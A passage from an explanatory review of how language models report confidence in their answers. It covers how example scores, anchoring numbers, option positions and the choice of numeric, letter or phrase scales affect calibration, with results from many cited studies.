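Chance may have determined the ranking of pairs that scored nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues checked how stable their results were by drawing repeated samples of 200 questions from larger sets. A typical estimate differed from the full-set value by about 0.025, and roughly one in twenty differed by more than 0.10. Averaging over three models and three tasks reduces this noise, but trying many pairs and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen pair ranked first by luck.

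The effect on accuracy is also hard to interpret. In the search, the example scores affected how many questions the models got right, which is possible because a model reads the examples before it answers. But in the full experiment, removing both the confidence request and the scores left accuracy about the same. Perhaps only badly chosen scores harm accuracy, or perhaps some of the differences in the search were noise.

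The different examples also complicate the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.191 for the base models, which saw two worked examples, and 0.287 for the instruction-tuned models, which saw only a sample score of 2. If the sample score influenced the reported scores, it would have lowered them, so it is unlikely to have caused overconfidence. The lack of worked examples could still have contributed.

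### Examples or no examples?

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with and without three worked examples in the prompt. It uses trivia questions from TriviaQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the examples for each came from that dataset's training set. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, three examples | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples |
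|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.0444 | 0.0423 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.0455 | 0.0429 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.0247 | 0.0237 |

The examples helped all three models on mathematics and hurt all three on trivia. Most of the changes were small, but Qwen3-8B got about 11% worse on TriviaQA. With examples, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct did slightly worse on trivia than scores drawn at random, which had a Brier score of 0.2745.

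The examples added sample questions, answers and scores together, so this comparison can't show which of them made the difference. The result still means that prompt writers can't assume examples will help, even with recent instruction-tuned models.

The next table lists the main options for the place where the score goes. The sample wordings are invented.

| Option | Sample wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
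| No example | "State the probability that your answer is correct, from 0 (impossible) to 100 (certain)." | *On Calibration of Large Language Models* compared no examples with three |
| Placeholder | "Confidence: [number from 0 to 100]" | Liu and colleagues preferred it to scored examples; Zhang and colleagues compared it with single scores |
| One score | "Confidence: 20" | Zhang and colleagues tried every whole number from 1 to 10 |
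| Spread of scores | Three sample answers, scored 20, 55 and 90 | Yang and colleagues tested it as part of a longer prompt |
| Random scores | Three sample answers, with scores drawn at random | Zhang and colleagues tried one random score in their search and used several in two other tasks |
| Scores matched to difficulty | Three sample answers, scored by how often the model gets each question right | Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-3 on arithmetic |

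### Showing the format without a score

A prompt can define the reply format precisely without including an example score. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models grade students' work and report their confidence in each grade. The models must reply with a JSON object in which a grade and a justification come before a confidence field. The instruction for that field is "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?", with 0 defined as "no confidence" and 100 as "certain". The field name starts with a 3, which keeps it third, so the model gives the grade before its confidence in that grade.

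This works best with models that reliably produce JSON. The endpoints of the scale are also numbers in the prompt, so they could conceivably pull scores toward them as an example would. But a scale needs endpoints, and naming both avoids favoring one side.

Placeholders are more common. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* ends with a format line that has "$CLASS" where the confidence should go. It then explains that CLASS stands for one of ten phrases, such as "Likely", which the model should write without the probability range beside it. This helps because the format line alone doesn't show whether to reply with a phrase, a range or both.

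When Zhang and colleagues' prompt had no example score, it also used a placeholder, a short description of the required number in angle brackets. Their search therefore compared a placeholder directly with single example scores. They preferred an example score of 2 for its balance of accuracy and correlation, so a placeholder isn't always the best choice by those criteria. It is still unknown whether a placeholder gives better calibration than a 2.

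A placeholder's main advantage is that its failures are easy to see. If a model copies "$CLASS" or "[number from 0 to 100]" into its reply, the program finds no valid score and the parse rate falls, whereas the program accepts a copied example score and no one notices. A placeholder is therefore a sensible starting point for an instruction-tuned model that can follow a format, but a base model usually needs real examples.

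### Choosing a single score

When a prompt needs one example score, a plausible value makes copying hard to detect. For instance, a model that sees the 75 in the *ConfidenceBench* sample might well have reported 75 without it. Copying is easier to detect when the example is a 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, because such low confidence is seldom justified when a model picks the most likely of a few options. A cluster of 2s would probably mean that the model was copying.

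A simple test is to run the same questions with two different example scores and see how far the average reported score moves. Suppose the average is 80 when the example is 75, and 74 when the example is 25. The pull of the example is then

$$\frac{80-74}{75-25}=0.12$$

so a change of 50 points in the example moved the average by 12% of that amount. A value of 0 would mean that the example had no effect on the average, and a value of 1 that the average moved as far as the example did. The test should include accuracy and AUROC as well, because the example may change the answers or their ranking without moving the average.

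### Several scores, arbitrary or measured

A spread of example scores shows the model that it may use the whole scale. Yang and colleagues' "combo" prompt includes such a spread, but it also differs from their other prompts in its instructions and its definition of the scale, so its results don't isolate the effect of the spread.

Zhang and colleagues give some indirect evidence on whether a wider spread of reported scores is desirable. They compared 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, adjusting for differences such as accuracy and model size. When the standard deviation of the reported scores was one point higher on the 0-to-10 scale, their correlation with token confidence was 0.041 higher on average, but the distance between stated and token confidence was 0.081 greater. Examples that encourage a wider spread might therefore improve the ranking of answers but make the scores less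 accurate. These are associations across existing results, so they don't show what would happen if someone deliberately widened the spread.

Giving sample answers random scores avoids favoring one value, but the scores can contradict the meaning of the scale. Zhang and colleagues put a random score from 0 to 10 after each sample answer in the two tasks where models wrote their own answers. One of their prompts contains a passage about videoconferencing and four sample answers with scores of 10, 1, 0 and 4. The prompt defines 0 as not believing the answer at all, but it gives that score to "in the 1980s", which it presents as the answer to a question about when digital telephone networks began.

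The models could still report informative scores after examples with random scores. For these tasks, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and measured how much their meaning varied, assuming that a confident model gives consistent answers. On TriviaQA, the correlation between stated confidence and consistency ranged from 0.153 to 0.591 for the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, and from −0.034 to 0.355 for the base versions. On CoQA, which asks about a given passage, it was at most 0.245 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.056 for the base ones. All of these prompts used random scores, so the results don't show whether better examples would have raised the correlations.

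Drawing new random scores for the examples in every question can also add noise to the ranking. If reported scores move towards the scores in the examples, two answers that should get the same score will get different ones. A fixed set of examples is more likely to shift all the scores in a similar way. Recalibration, which maps raw scores to observed accuracy using a rule fitted on separate labelled data, can correct a consistent shift but can't remove the noise.

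The most principled way to set the example scores is to measure them. A researcher could ask the model each question 20 times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how many answers are correct. A question it gets right 14 times out of 20 would have an example score of 70. The set should include questions that the model often gets wrong, so that some of the measured scores are low.

Lin and colleagues' 50-example prompt came close to this, but it was shown to work on an old base model, GPT-3, and a narrow range of arithmetic problems. The method also needs questions with known answers, and the scores apply only to the model that made the attempts, since a stronger model might get all 20 right.

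A control could show whether measuring the example scores is worth the effort. The researcher shuffles the scores among the same sample questions and answers, so that some hard questions have high scores. If shuffling makes calibration or ranking worse, the model is using the link between difficulty and confidence. If it makes no difference, the model is probably using only the format and range of values from the examples, and arbitrary scores would work as well.

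## Why do models follow the examples, and are smaller models more affected?

During training, a language model learns to predict each token from the text before it. Words and numbers that have just appeared are likely to appear again, so a prompt that contains "Confidence: 75" probably makes another 75 more likely. This would explain why reported scores move towards the scores in the examples, but most of the evidence comes from tasks in which the model picks an answer rather than reports its confidence.

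### Frequent, recent and common answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested few-shot prompts on GPT-2 and on three sizes of GPT-3, with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. One task was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With four labelled examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 ranged from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, depending on the order of the examples.

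The researchers traced these swings to three biases, one of which favors answers that appear often in the examples. When the smallest GPT-3 had to complete facts such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although the correct answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time. A single example can also have this effect. In a task with 14 possible topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's topic.

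GPT-3 was also more likely to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

The third bias favors words that are common in training text, and it occurs even without examples. GPT-3 chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two were equally frequent in the test. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a related preference for popular answers. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size but the preference didn't shrink. It was weaker but still present in GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and weakest in the reasoning model o1-mini.

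### Option letters and positions

Some confidence prompts offer a lettered list of ratings, so a model's preference for one letter or position could change the confidence it reports. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this preference on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They moved the correct answer to A in every question, then to B, C and D. A model with no preference would be equally accurate each time. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions when the models answered without reasoning first.

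| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The examples had by far the largest effect on the smallest model and little effect on the two largest. The models in between show no steady trend, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse with examples than Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in the examples may have been unevenly distributed.

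*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) tested that explanation more directly by rearranging the options in the examples so that the same letter was always correct. This significantly changed the accuracy of smaller models and had some effect on larger ones.

An option's letter may matter as well as its place in the list. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), Zheng and colleagues traced the preference for certain options to a bias towards particular tokens. If so, a model might rate its confidence "A" partly because it tends to write "A".

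### Numbers as anchors

Anchoring is a human bias in which an arbitrary number shifts a later estimate towards it. Language models show a similar bias. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. One prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by two and another understated it by two, so the stated numbers differed by four.

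GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported counts that differed by 3.3 to 3.7 between the two prompts. The pull of the stated number, calculated as for an example score, was therefore 0.82 to 0.94. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more.

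Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had pulls of only about 0.05 and 0.04. Both also reported too few errors under every prompt, so their pulls may be small simply because they tend to report few errors, whatever number the prompt contained.

These results probably overstate how much an example score would affect the confidence a model reports. The prompts presented the number as a fact about the passage, and Yang points out that the models may have been following instructions or imitating the prompt. An example score belongs to a different question or to none, so a model is probably less likely to adopt it.

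Reasoning may not remove the effect. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found that longer reasoning didn't reduce anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it slightly on all five test items, but not quite to a statistically significant degree. Li and colleagues, however, found that longer reasoning nearly removed DeepSeek-V3.2's preference for options in certain positions.

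Anchors may also have more effect on questions where the model is unsure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but remain susceptible when their confidence is low, whether or not their answers are correct. An example score might therefore distort ratings most on uncertain questions, where a good rating is most useful.

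### Which biases affect confidence scores?

For confidence scores, the clearest evidence is of models copying the numbers in the examples. Yang and colleagues found that Gemma 1.1 2B very often gave one of the example scores. Some of those scores, such as 47% and 77%, would seldom appear by coincidence.

The table compares the evidence for each bias.

| Bias towards | Status for confidence scores |
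|---|---|
| A score in the examples (exact copying) | Shown in Gemma 1.1 2B by Yang and colleagues |
| A high number in the prompt | Shown in three base models by Zhang and colleagues, whose very high example scores raised the reported ones |
| The most frequent example score | Partly shown: identical example scores narrowed the range in the same three models |
| The last example score | Inferred from GPT-3's answers in other tasks |
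| Common words or numbers | Inferred; frequent scores of 8 and 10 fit this bias, but also fit overconfidence |
| Certain letters or positions | Inferred from exam questions |

A researcher could easily test for a bias towards the last score by reversing the order of the sample answers and their scores, then checking whether the average reported score moves towards the new last one.

A model's own earlier scores might also anchor its later ones. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the prediction that stated confidence would rise over five turns of a conversation. Confidence instead fell by about 3 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hardly changed in GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. On factual and technical questions, it started near 100%, which left little room for a rise.

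### Correcting for the bias

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled data, only the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. It has four steps:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the real question with a content-free input such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. With one negative and one positive review as examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, although it should have been 50%.
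3. Ask the real question, and divide each label's probability by the one from step 2.
4. Choose the label with the highest result.

If $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$ for the real question and $b_i$ its probability for the content-free input, the corrected probability is

$$q_i=\frac{p_i/b_i}{\sum_j p_j/b_j}$$

The sum only rescales the results to add up to 1 and doesn't affect the choice. Suppose a confidence prompt offers the labels "high", "medium" and "low".

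| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Real question | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Real question ÷ content-free input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Corrected probability | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The correction changes the model's reported confidence from high to low, because "low" is twice as probable for this question as it is when the input is "N/A".

On the original tasks, the correction raised GPT-3's average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Accuracy depended on the choice of content-free input, so the researchers averaged the probabilities from three such inputs. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input and 79.4% with "the man."

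Zhao and colleagues call this method contextual calibration and compare it to zeroing a set of scales before weighing something. "Calibration" usually means matching confidence to accuracy, but this method doesn't check one against the other, so answers rated "high" after the correction could still be wrong half the time.

### Should the baseline be even?

The correction assumes that an unbiased model would give every label the same probability when the input has no content. This is reasonable for film reviews if half of them are positive, but confidence labels needn't be equally common. If a model answers 95% of easy questions correctly, it should rate most of its answers to them "high". Dividing by the probabilities from the content-free input treats that tendency as an error and could turn many justified high ratings into low ones.

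"N/A" isn't a neutral question either, because it has no correct answer. A model that answers it should report low confidence, not an even mix of the three labels. A strong preference for "high" on this input is a bad sign, but it doesn't measure how far off the ratings of real questions are.

One could replace the even baseline with a target $t_i$, the share of answers that should have each label:

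$$q_i=\frac{t_i\,p_i/b_i}{\sum_j t_j\,p_j/b_j}$$

If the correct target shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they cancel the content-free probabilities in the example, so the corrected values are the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rating is "high" again. The result depends on the target shares, and estimating them requires labelled questions. Someone who has labelled questions can use ordinary recalibration instead.

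*Calibration in Deep Learning* describes two later methods that estimate the bias differently. One replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. The other, Batch Calibration, was a response to inaccurate bias estimates in earlier methods and averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real inputs. Batch Calibration has the same weakness for confidence labels, because a model that is rightly confident about most of the batch would appear biased.

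With only two labels, the correction also doesn't change how answers rank by their odds of "high", because it multiplies those odds by the same factor for every question. It can still help if the model reports "high" every time, because it moves the cut-off so that some answers can fall below it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' film-review prompts, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

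For confidence prompts, the content-free input is therefore more useful for detecting the examples' influence than for correcting it. If changing the example scores also changes the model's rating of "N/A", the examples must have caused the change, since there is no question to rate. This test works even with closed models whose token probabilities aren't available, because one can compare ratings over repeated runs.

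### Small and large models in 2024

Yang and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of model sizes for confidence prompts. They tested 17 prompts on 10 question sets and 11 instruction-tuned models: Gemma 1.1 (2 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), Qwen1.5 (7, 32, 72 and 110 billion), GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The questions covered science, common sense, logic, trivia and popular misconceptions, and all the sets except TriviaQA were multiple choice.

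The comparison was between the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the seven larger or commercial ones. It excluded Gemma 1.1 2B, whose confidence scores were almost unrelated to its accuracy.

Asking for the probability that the answer is correct, instead of a "confidence score", helped the small models most. Worked examples, a ranked list of four guesses, and the elaborate "combo" prompt all made the small models' scores significantly less reliable. For the large models, examples and ranked guesses helped more than simple rewording, and "combo" worked best, with an ECE of about 0.07.

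A later paper, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, cites this finding as the reason for asking small models for a probability.

Copying can't fully explain why the examples harmed the small models. Yang and colleagues removed every reply whose score matched an example score before they measured calibration, and the harm still appeared in the remaining replies. Small models may have had trouble with the longer prompt, or shifted their scores towards the example scores without copying them. They could also have been misled because the sample answers and their scores matched poorly, although the large models improved with the same examples.

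The large models were also more accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Most of the improvement in calibration between models came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If a model always reports 90%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10 when its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A large model's low ECE is therefore less impressive than it looks, but the difference in accuracy doesn't explain why the best prompt differed between the groups.

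### Does size predict sensitivity to the prompt?

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested whether larger models give steadier answers when the prompt changes, using ten instruction-tuned models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each model, they measured the difference between its highest and lowest accuracy across four wordings of the task, one of which included three worked examples.

Model size had no statistically significant correlation with this spread on any of the five tasks. A negative correlation would mean that larger models were steadier. The correlations were 0.26 for film reviews, 0.47 for sentence pairs, −0.24 for news topics, 0.02 for science questions and 0.30 for MMLU-Pro exam questions. On film reviews, the spread was 0.084 for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini but 0.500 for Mistral-7B, which is almost twice as large.

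With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect of model size could easily go unnoticed. Some of the spread may come from the scoring. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a spread of 0.916 on film reviews, so its accuracy was at most 8.4% with one wording. Guessing would give about 50%, so the scoring program probably failed to find the answers in many replies. Without this model, the correlation for film reviews drops from 0.26 to about 0.12, which is still no sign that larger models are steadier.

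This result is compatible with the 2024 study. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the accuracy of answers, while Yang and colleagues measured the calibration of confidence scores. The model sizes also hardly overlap. Karmakar and Chatterjee's largest model would count as small in the study by Yang and colleagues, so their tests could not have detected a change somewhere above 8 billion parameters.

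The studies also tested different effects of prompts. The large models in the 2024 study responded strongly to the examples, and their calibration improved. So a model can be very sensitive to the prompt and still benefit from a complicated one.

Older results also suggest that size doesn't consistently reduce sensitivity to the examples. When Zhao and colleagues varied the set of four examples for film reviews, GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.2 points at 2.7 billion parameters and 3.3 at 175 billion. On CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the larger model's accuracy varied more, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points compared with 11.9 for the smaller model.

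Among the 30 models Zhang and colleagues tested, the effect of size depended on training. In larger base models, stated confidence tended to follow token confidence more closely. In instruction-tuned models, this link stayed about the same or weakened with size, partly because the larger models' token confidence was often close to 1 whatever the question.

### Evidence from large models in 2026

There seems to be no published test of how example scores affect stated confidence in the largest models of 2026. The closest is *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, where worked examples changed the Brier score least in the largest model tested, gpt-oss-20b, which is still small by current standards. The models also had to estimate their chance of answering correctly before they answered, which is a different task from rating a finished answer.

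Results from other tasks conflict. Five worked examples barely changed the position preferences of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which suggests that very large models may be less affected by unhelpful patterns in the examples. But GPT-5.4 followed a false error count closely, with a pull of 0.82, which shows that a large model can still give great weight to a number in the prompt. It is therefore worth testing the effect of an example score in a prompt, whatever the model's size.

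## Should the prompt ask for a number, a letter or a phrase?

A confidence prompt can ask for a number, a letter or a phrase, but measures such as ECE and the Brier score need a number. A program can convert a reply of "85" by dividing by 100, but someone has to decide which number "fairly certain" stands for. The table lists the common scales.

| Scale | What the model writes | Conversion to a value from 0 to 1 | What can go wrong |
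|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A decimal, such as 0.85 | None | The model may reply in percent |
| 0 to 100 | A whole number | Divide by 100 | Models use few of the 101 values |
| 0 to 10 | A whole number | Divide by 10 | The scale can't show differences smaller than 0.1 |
| Letters from E to A | One letter | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in Yang and colleagues | Only five levels, and the model may favor certain letters |
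| Phrases | "Fairly certain" | Six values from 0 to 1.0 in Kumar and colleagues | The researcher's value may not match the model's use of the phrase |
| Phrases with probability ranges | "Almost certain" | For example, the middle of the range | The range may not match the model's use of the phrase |

The way phrases are converted to numbers can change the calibration result even when the replies stay the same. Suppose a model picks the top phrase for every answer and 90% of its answers are correct. Yang and colleagues count their top phrase, "very high", as 0.9, which would make the ECE zero. Kumar and colleagues count theirs, "very certain", as 1.0, which would make the ECE 0.10. AUROC would be the same under both conversions.

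When a study compares two numeric scales, any example score in the prompts should be equivalent on both. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which tests models that grade other models' work, illustrates the format in its prompts with 0.3 on one scale and 30 on the other.

### How likely is "likely"?

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven probability words into numbers from 0 to 100. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open ones. They compared the models' replies with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

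On average, the models put the words in the same order as people did. Their average values were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher for most of the other words. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People disagree about this word, with some putting it near 0 and others near 50.

Evenly spaced values are also a poor guide to how people use opposites. The values for "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100 if the two words were symmetrical, but they added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

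An earlier set of models differed more from people. *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (Ballon, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tang, Shen and Kejriwal had models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4.0 interpret each of 17 phrases in dozens of scenarios. The models' probabilities differed significantly from people's for 13 of the phrases. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. On several phrases, GPT-3.5 was closer to people than the newer GPT-4 was.

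Both experiments measured how models interpret these words, but a model may use them differently when it writes. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a matching phrase, and then asking in a separate request what number the phrase meant. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. If a researcher converts one of those models' phrases to numbers by asking it what they mean, the resulting scale could be meaningless.

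It is safer to measure how often answers with each phrase are correct. Kumar and colleagues published enough figures to do this for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. They scored "very certain" as 1.0 and "fairly certain" as 0.8. These two phrases made up 90% to 98% of the replies on each set of questions. The table gives the share of correct answers for each phrase, calculated from their counts.

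| Questions | "Very certain" | "Fairly certain" |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 86% | 65% |
| QASC (combining science facts) | 84% | 45% |
| RiddleSense (riddles) | 84% | 62% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 88% | 75% |
| ARC (science) | 88% | 76% |

"Very certain" meant nearly the same probability on all five sets, though less than 100%. "Fairly certain" ranged from below 50% to about 75%, so a probability measured for the phrase on one kind of question may be badly wrong on another. The same can happen with a number, but a phrase has no obvious default value to check against.

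### The case for phrases

Kumar and colleagues argued that a number such as 7 out of 10 may mean different things to different models, because models lack the experience that people use to interpret it. But models are trained on a great deal of ordinary language, in which "fairly certain" is stronger than "moderately certain". A verbal scale should therefore produce more consistent ratings.

The argument is reasonable for the order of the phrases, and the models in the Petridis experiment ranked them as people do. It is weaker for the size of the steps between phrases. Models have also been trained on many percentages, so it isn't obvious that they interpret words better than numbers.

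Kumar and colleagues tested their design on text-davinci-003 by adding its parts to a prompt with a verbal scale. The first part described the answer as another model's, and the second repeated the answer options. They scored how well the order of the ratings matched the order of token confidence, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match.

| Prompt | CommonsenseQA | QASC | RiddleSense | OpenBookQA | ARC | Average |
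|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 100 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.312 |
| Phrases | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.318 |
| Phrases, third person | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.280 |
| Phrases, options shown | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.324 |
| Phrases, third person, options shown | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.314 |

The full design had the best result on two sets of questions, but it did clearly worse than the plain number on RiddleSense and OpenBookQA, and the averages are almost equal. The first two rows compare phrases with numbers most fairly, because nothing else in the prompt changes. Phrases improved the result by 0.03 on ARC and made almost no difference on the other sets.

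Even the 0.03 difference may be noise, because text-davinci-003 scored 0.30 on RiddleSense in this test but 0.35 in the paper's main results, with what appears to be the same full design. These scores also measure agreement with token confidence, so they don't show which scale is better calibrated.

Much broader evidence favors words. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. It found that uncertainty expressed in language was better calibrated than either stated numbers or token probabilities, and also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious argument against asking for numbers by default. But the result applies to the researchers' whole method, including how they scored the language, so another set of phrases with arbitrary values might not do as well.

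### Phrases with stated ranges

A prompt can reduce the guesswork by defining each phrase for the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, for example, uses ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. If the model follows the definitions, a program that records the middle of a phrase's range is off by at most 0.05.

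GPT-4 usually reads "likely" as about 80%, so a prompt that defined it as 60% to 70% would have required GPT-4 to depart from that reading. Sharp boundaries also match ordinary speech poorly. Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, note that people use words like "likely" in a graded way, with each word fitting some probabilities best and others less well.

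The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The phrases separated right from wrong answers less well than token confidence did, but they still helped predict when a model would decline to answer. The researchers didn't compare the phrases with plain numbers or undefined phrases, so it is unknown whether the ranges helped.

### Why scores gather on a few values

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, made the most direct comparison of numeric scales. Their six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. They used questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and varied only the scale in the prompt. Each prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty.

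On the scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common scores made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 values. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of its replies.

Scores cluster on round values, probably because round numbers are common in the text that models learn from. Dai and Wang found that in Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, over 92% of the probability among the most likely replies was on multiples of five. Unusual ranges weakened this pattern but didn't remove it. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the replies, though they are only seven of the 36 whole numbers in that range. Up to 21% of the replies also fell clearly outside the range, so using an unusual scale is not a good way to prevent round scores.

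A preference for round numbers doesn't explain why the scores are so high, since 50 is as round as 95. The models answered most questions correctly, but their scores were still too high. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it gave a score of 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it gave 100.

Earlier models had the same problem. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer to 250 logic questions a confidence score of 100, although they got only 62% to 70% right.

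Pawitan and Holmes also asked for fair betting odds on another set of questions. Odds of 3:1 in favor of an answer mean a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The models used this scale in very different ways, although each was right about 70% of the time, so asking for odds seems to have replaced one problem with another. GPT-4o offered even odds 55% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo offered even odds or lower on every question, and Mistral Large 2 nearly always offered higher than even odds.

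A model can state nearly the same confidence for answers whose token probabilities differ. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), every model usually stated a confidence above 80, in multiples of five, whether or not its answer was correct. The models' token probabilities varied more and were more often high for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

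One likely reason is that the model has to pick a single number. Suppose it gives "95" a probability of 0.9 for one question, and for another it gives "95" a probability of 0.5 and "70" a probability of 0.4. If the program always takes the most probable reply, it records 95 both times, and adding more numbers to the scale doesn't recover the difference.

### Is a finer scale better?

On a scale from 0 to 100, 94% of GPT-5.2's scores were multiples of five, so it was effectively using something close to a 21-point scale. When the prompt offered a scale from 0 to 20, which also has 21 values, only 61% of its scores on MMLU were multiples of five. The shorter scale seems to have made the model give numbers that it rarely gave on the longer one.

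To compare the scales, Dai and Wang used a measure called meta-d′. It takes the share of correct answers with a score above some cut-off ($H$) and the share of wrong answers above it ($F$), converts both to positions on a normal curve, and subtracts:

$$\text{meta-}d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36. A value of 0 means the scores carry no information about correctness. Dividing meta-d′ by a baseline called d′ gives the M-ratio, which is meant to adjust for the difficulty of the questions. The table averages the M-ratio over seven models, including Llama-3-8B, and ECE over the six main ones.

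| Scale | M-ratio (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

Every model had its best M-ratio on the scale from 0 to 20. GPT-5.2's rose only from 0.92 to 0.95, but Llama-3-8B's rose from 0.71 to 0.79. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the gain was the same when the prompt reversed the scale so that the lowest number meant certainty.

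The consistency is impressive, but the measure may favor some scales. Dai and Wang converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and set the cut-off for high confidence at 0.9 or 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.9, 95 out of 100 counts as high confidence, but when scores are out of 10, only a 10 does. Some of the difference between scales could therefore come from where the cut-off falls. Dai and Wang's formula for d′ also uses the confidence scores, so d′ doesn't measure only how hard the questions are. AUROC doesn't need a cut-off, but they published it only for the 0 to 100 scale.

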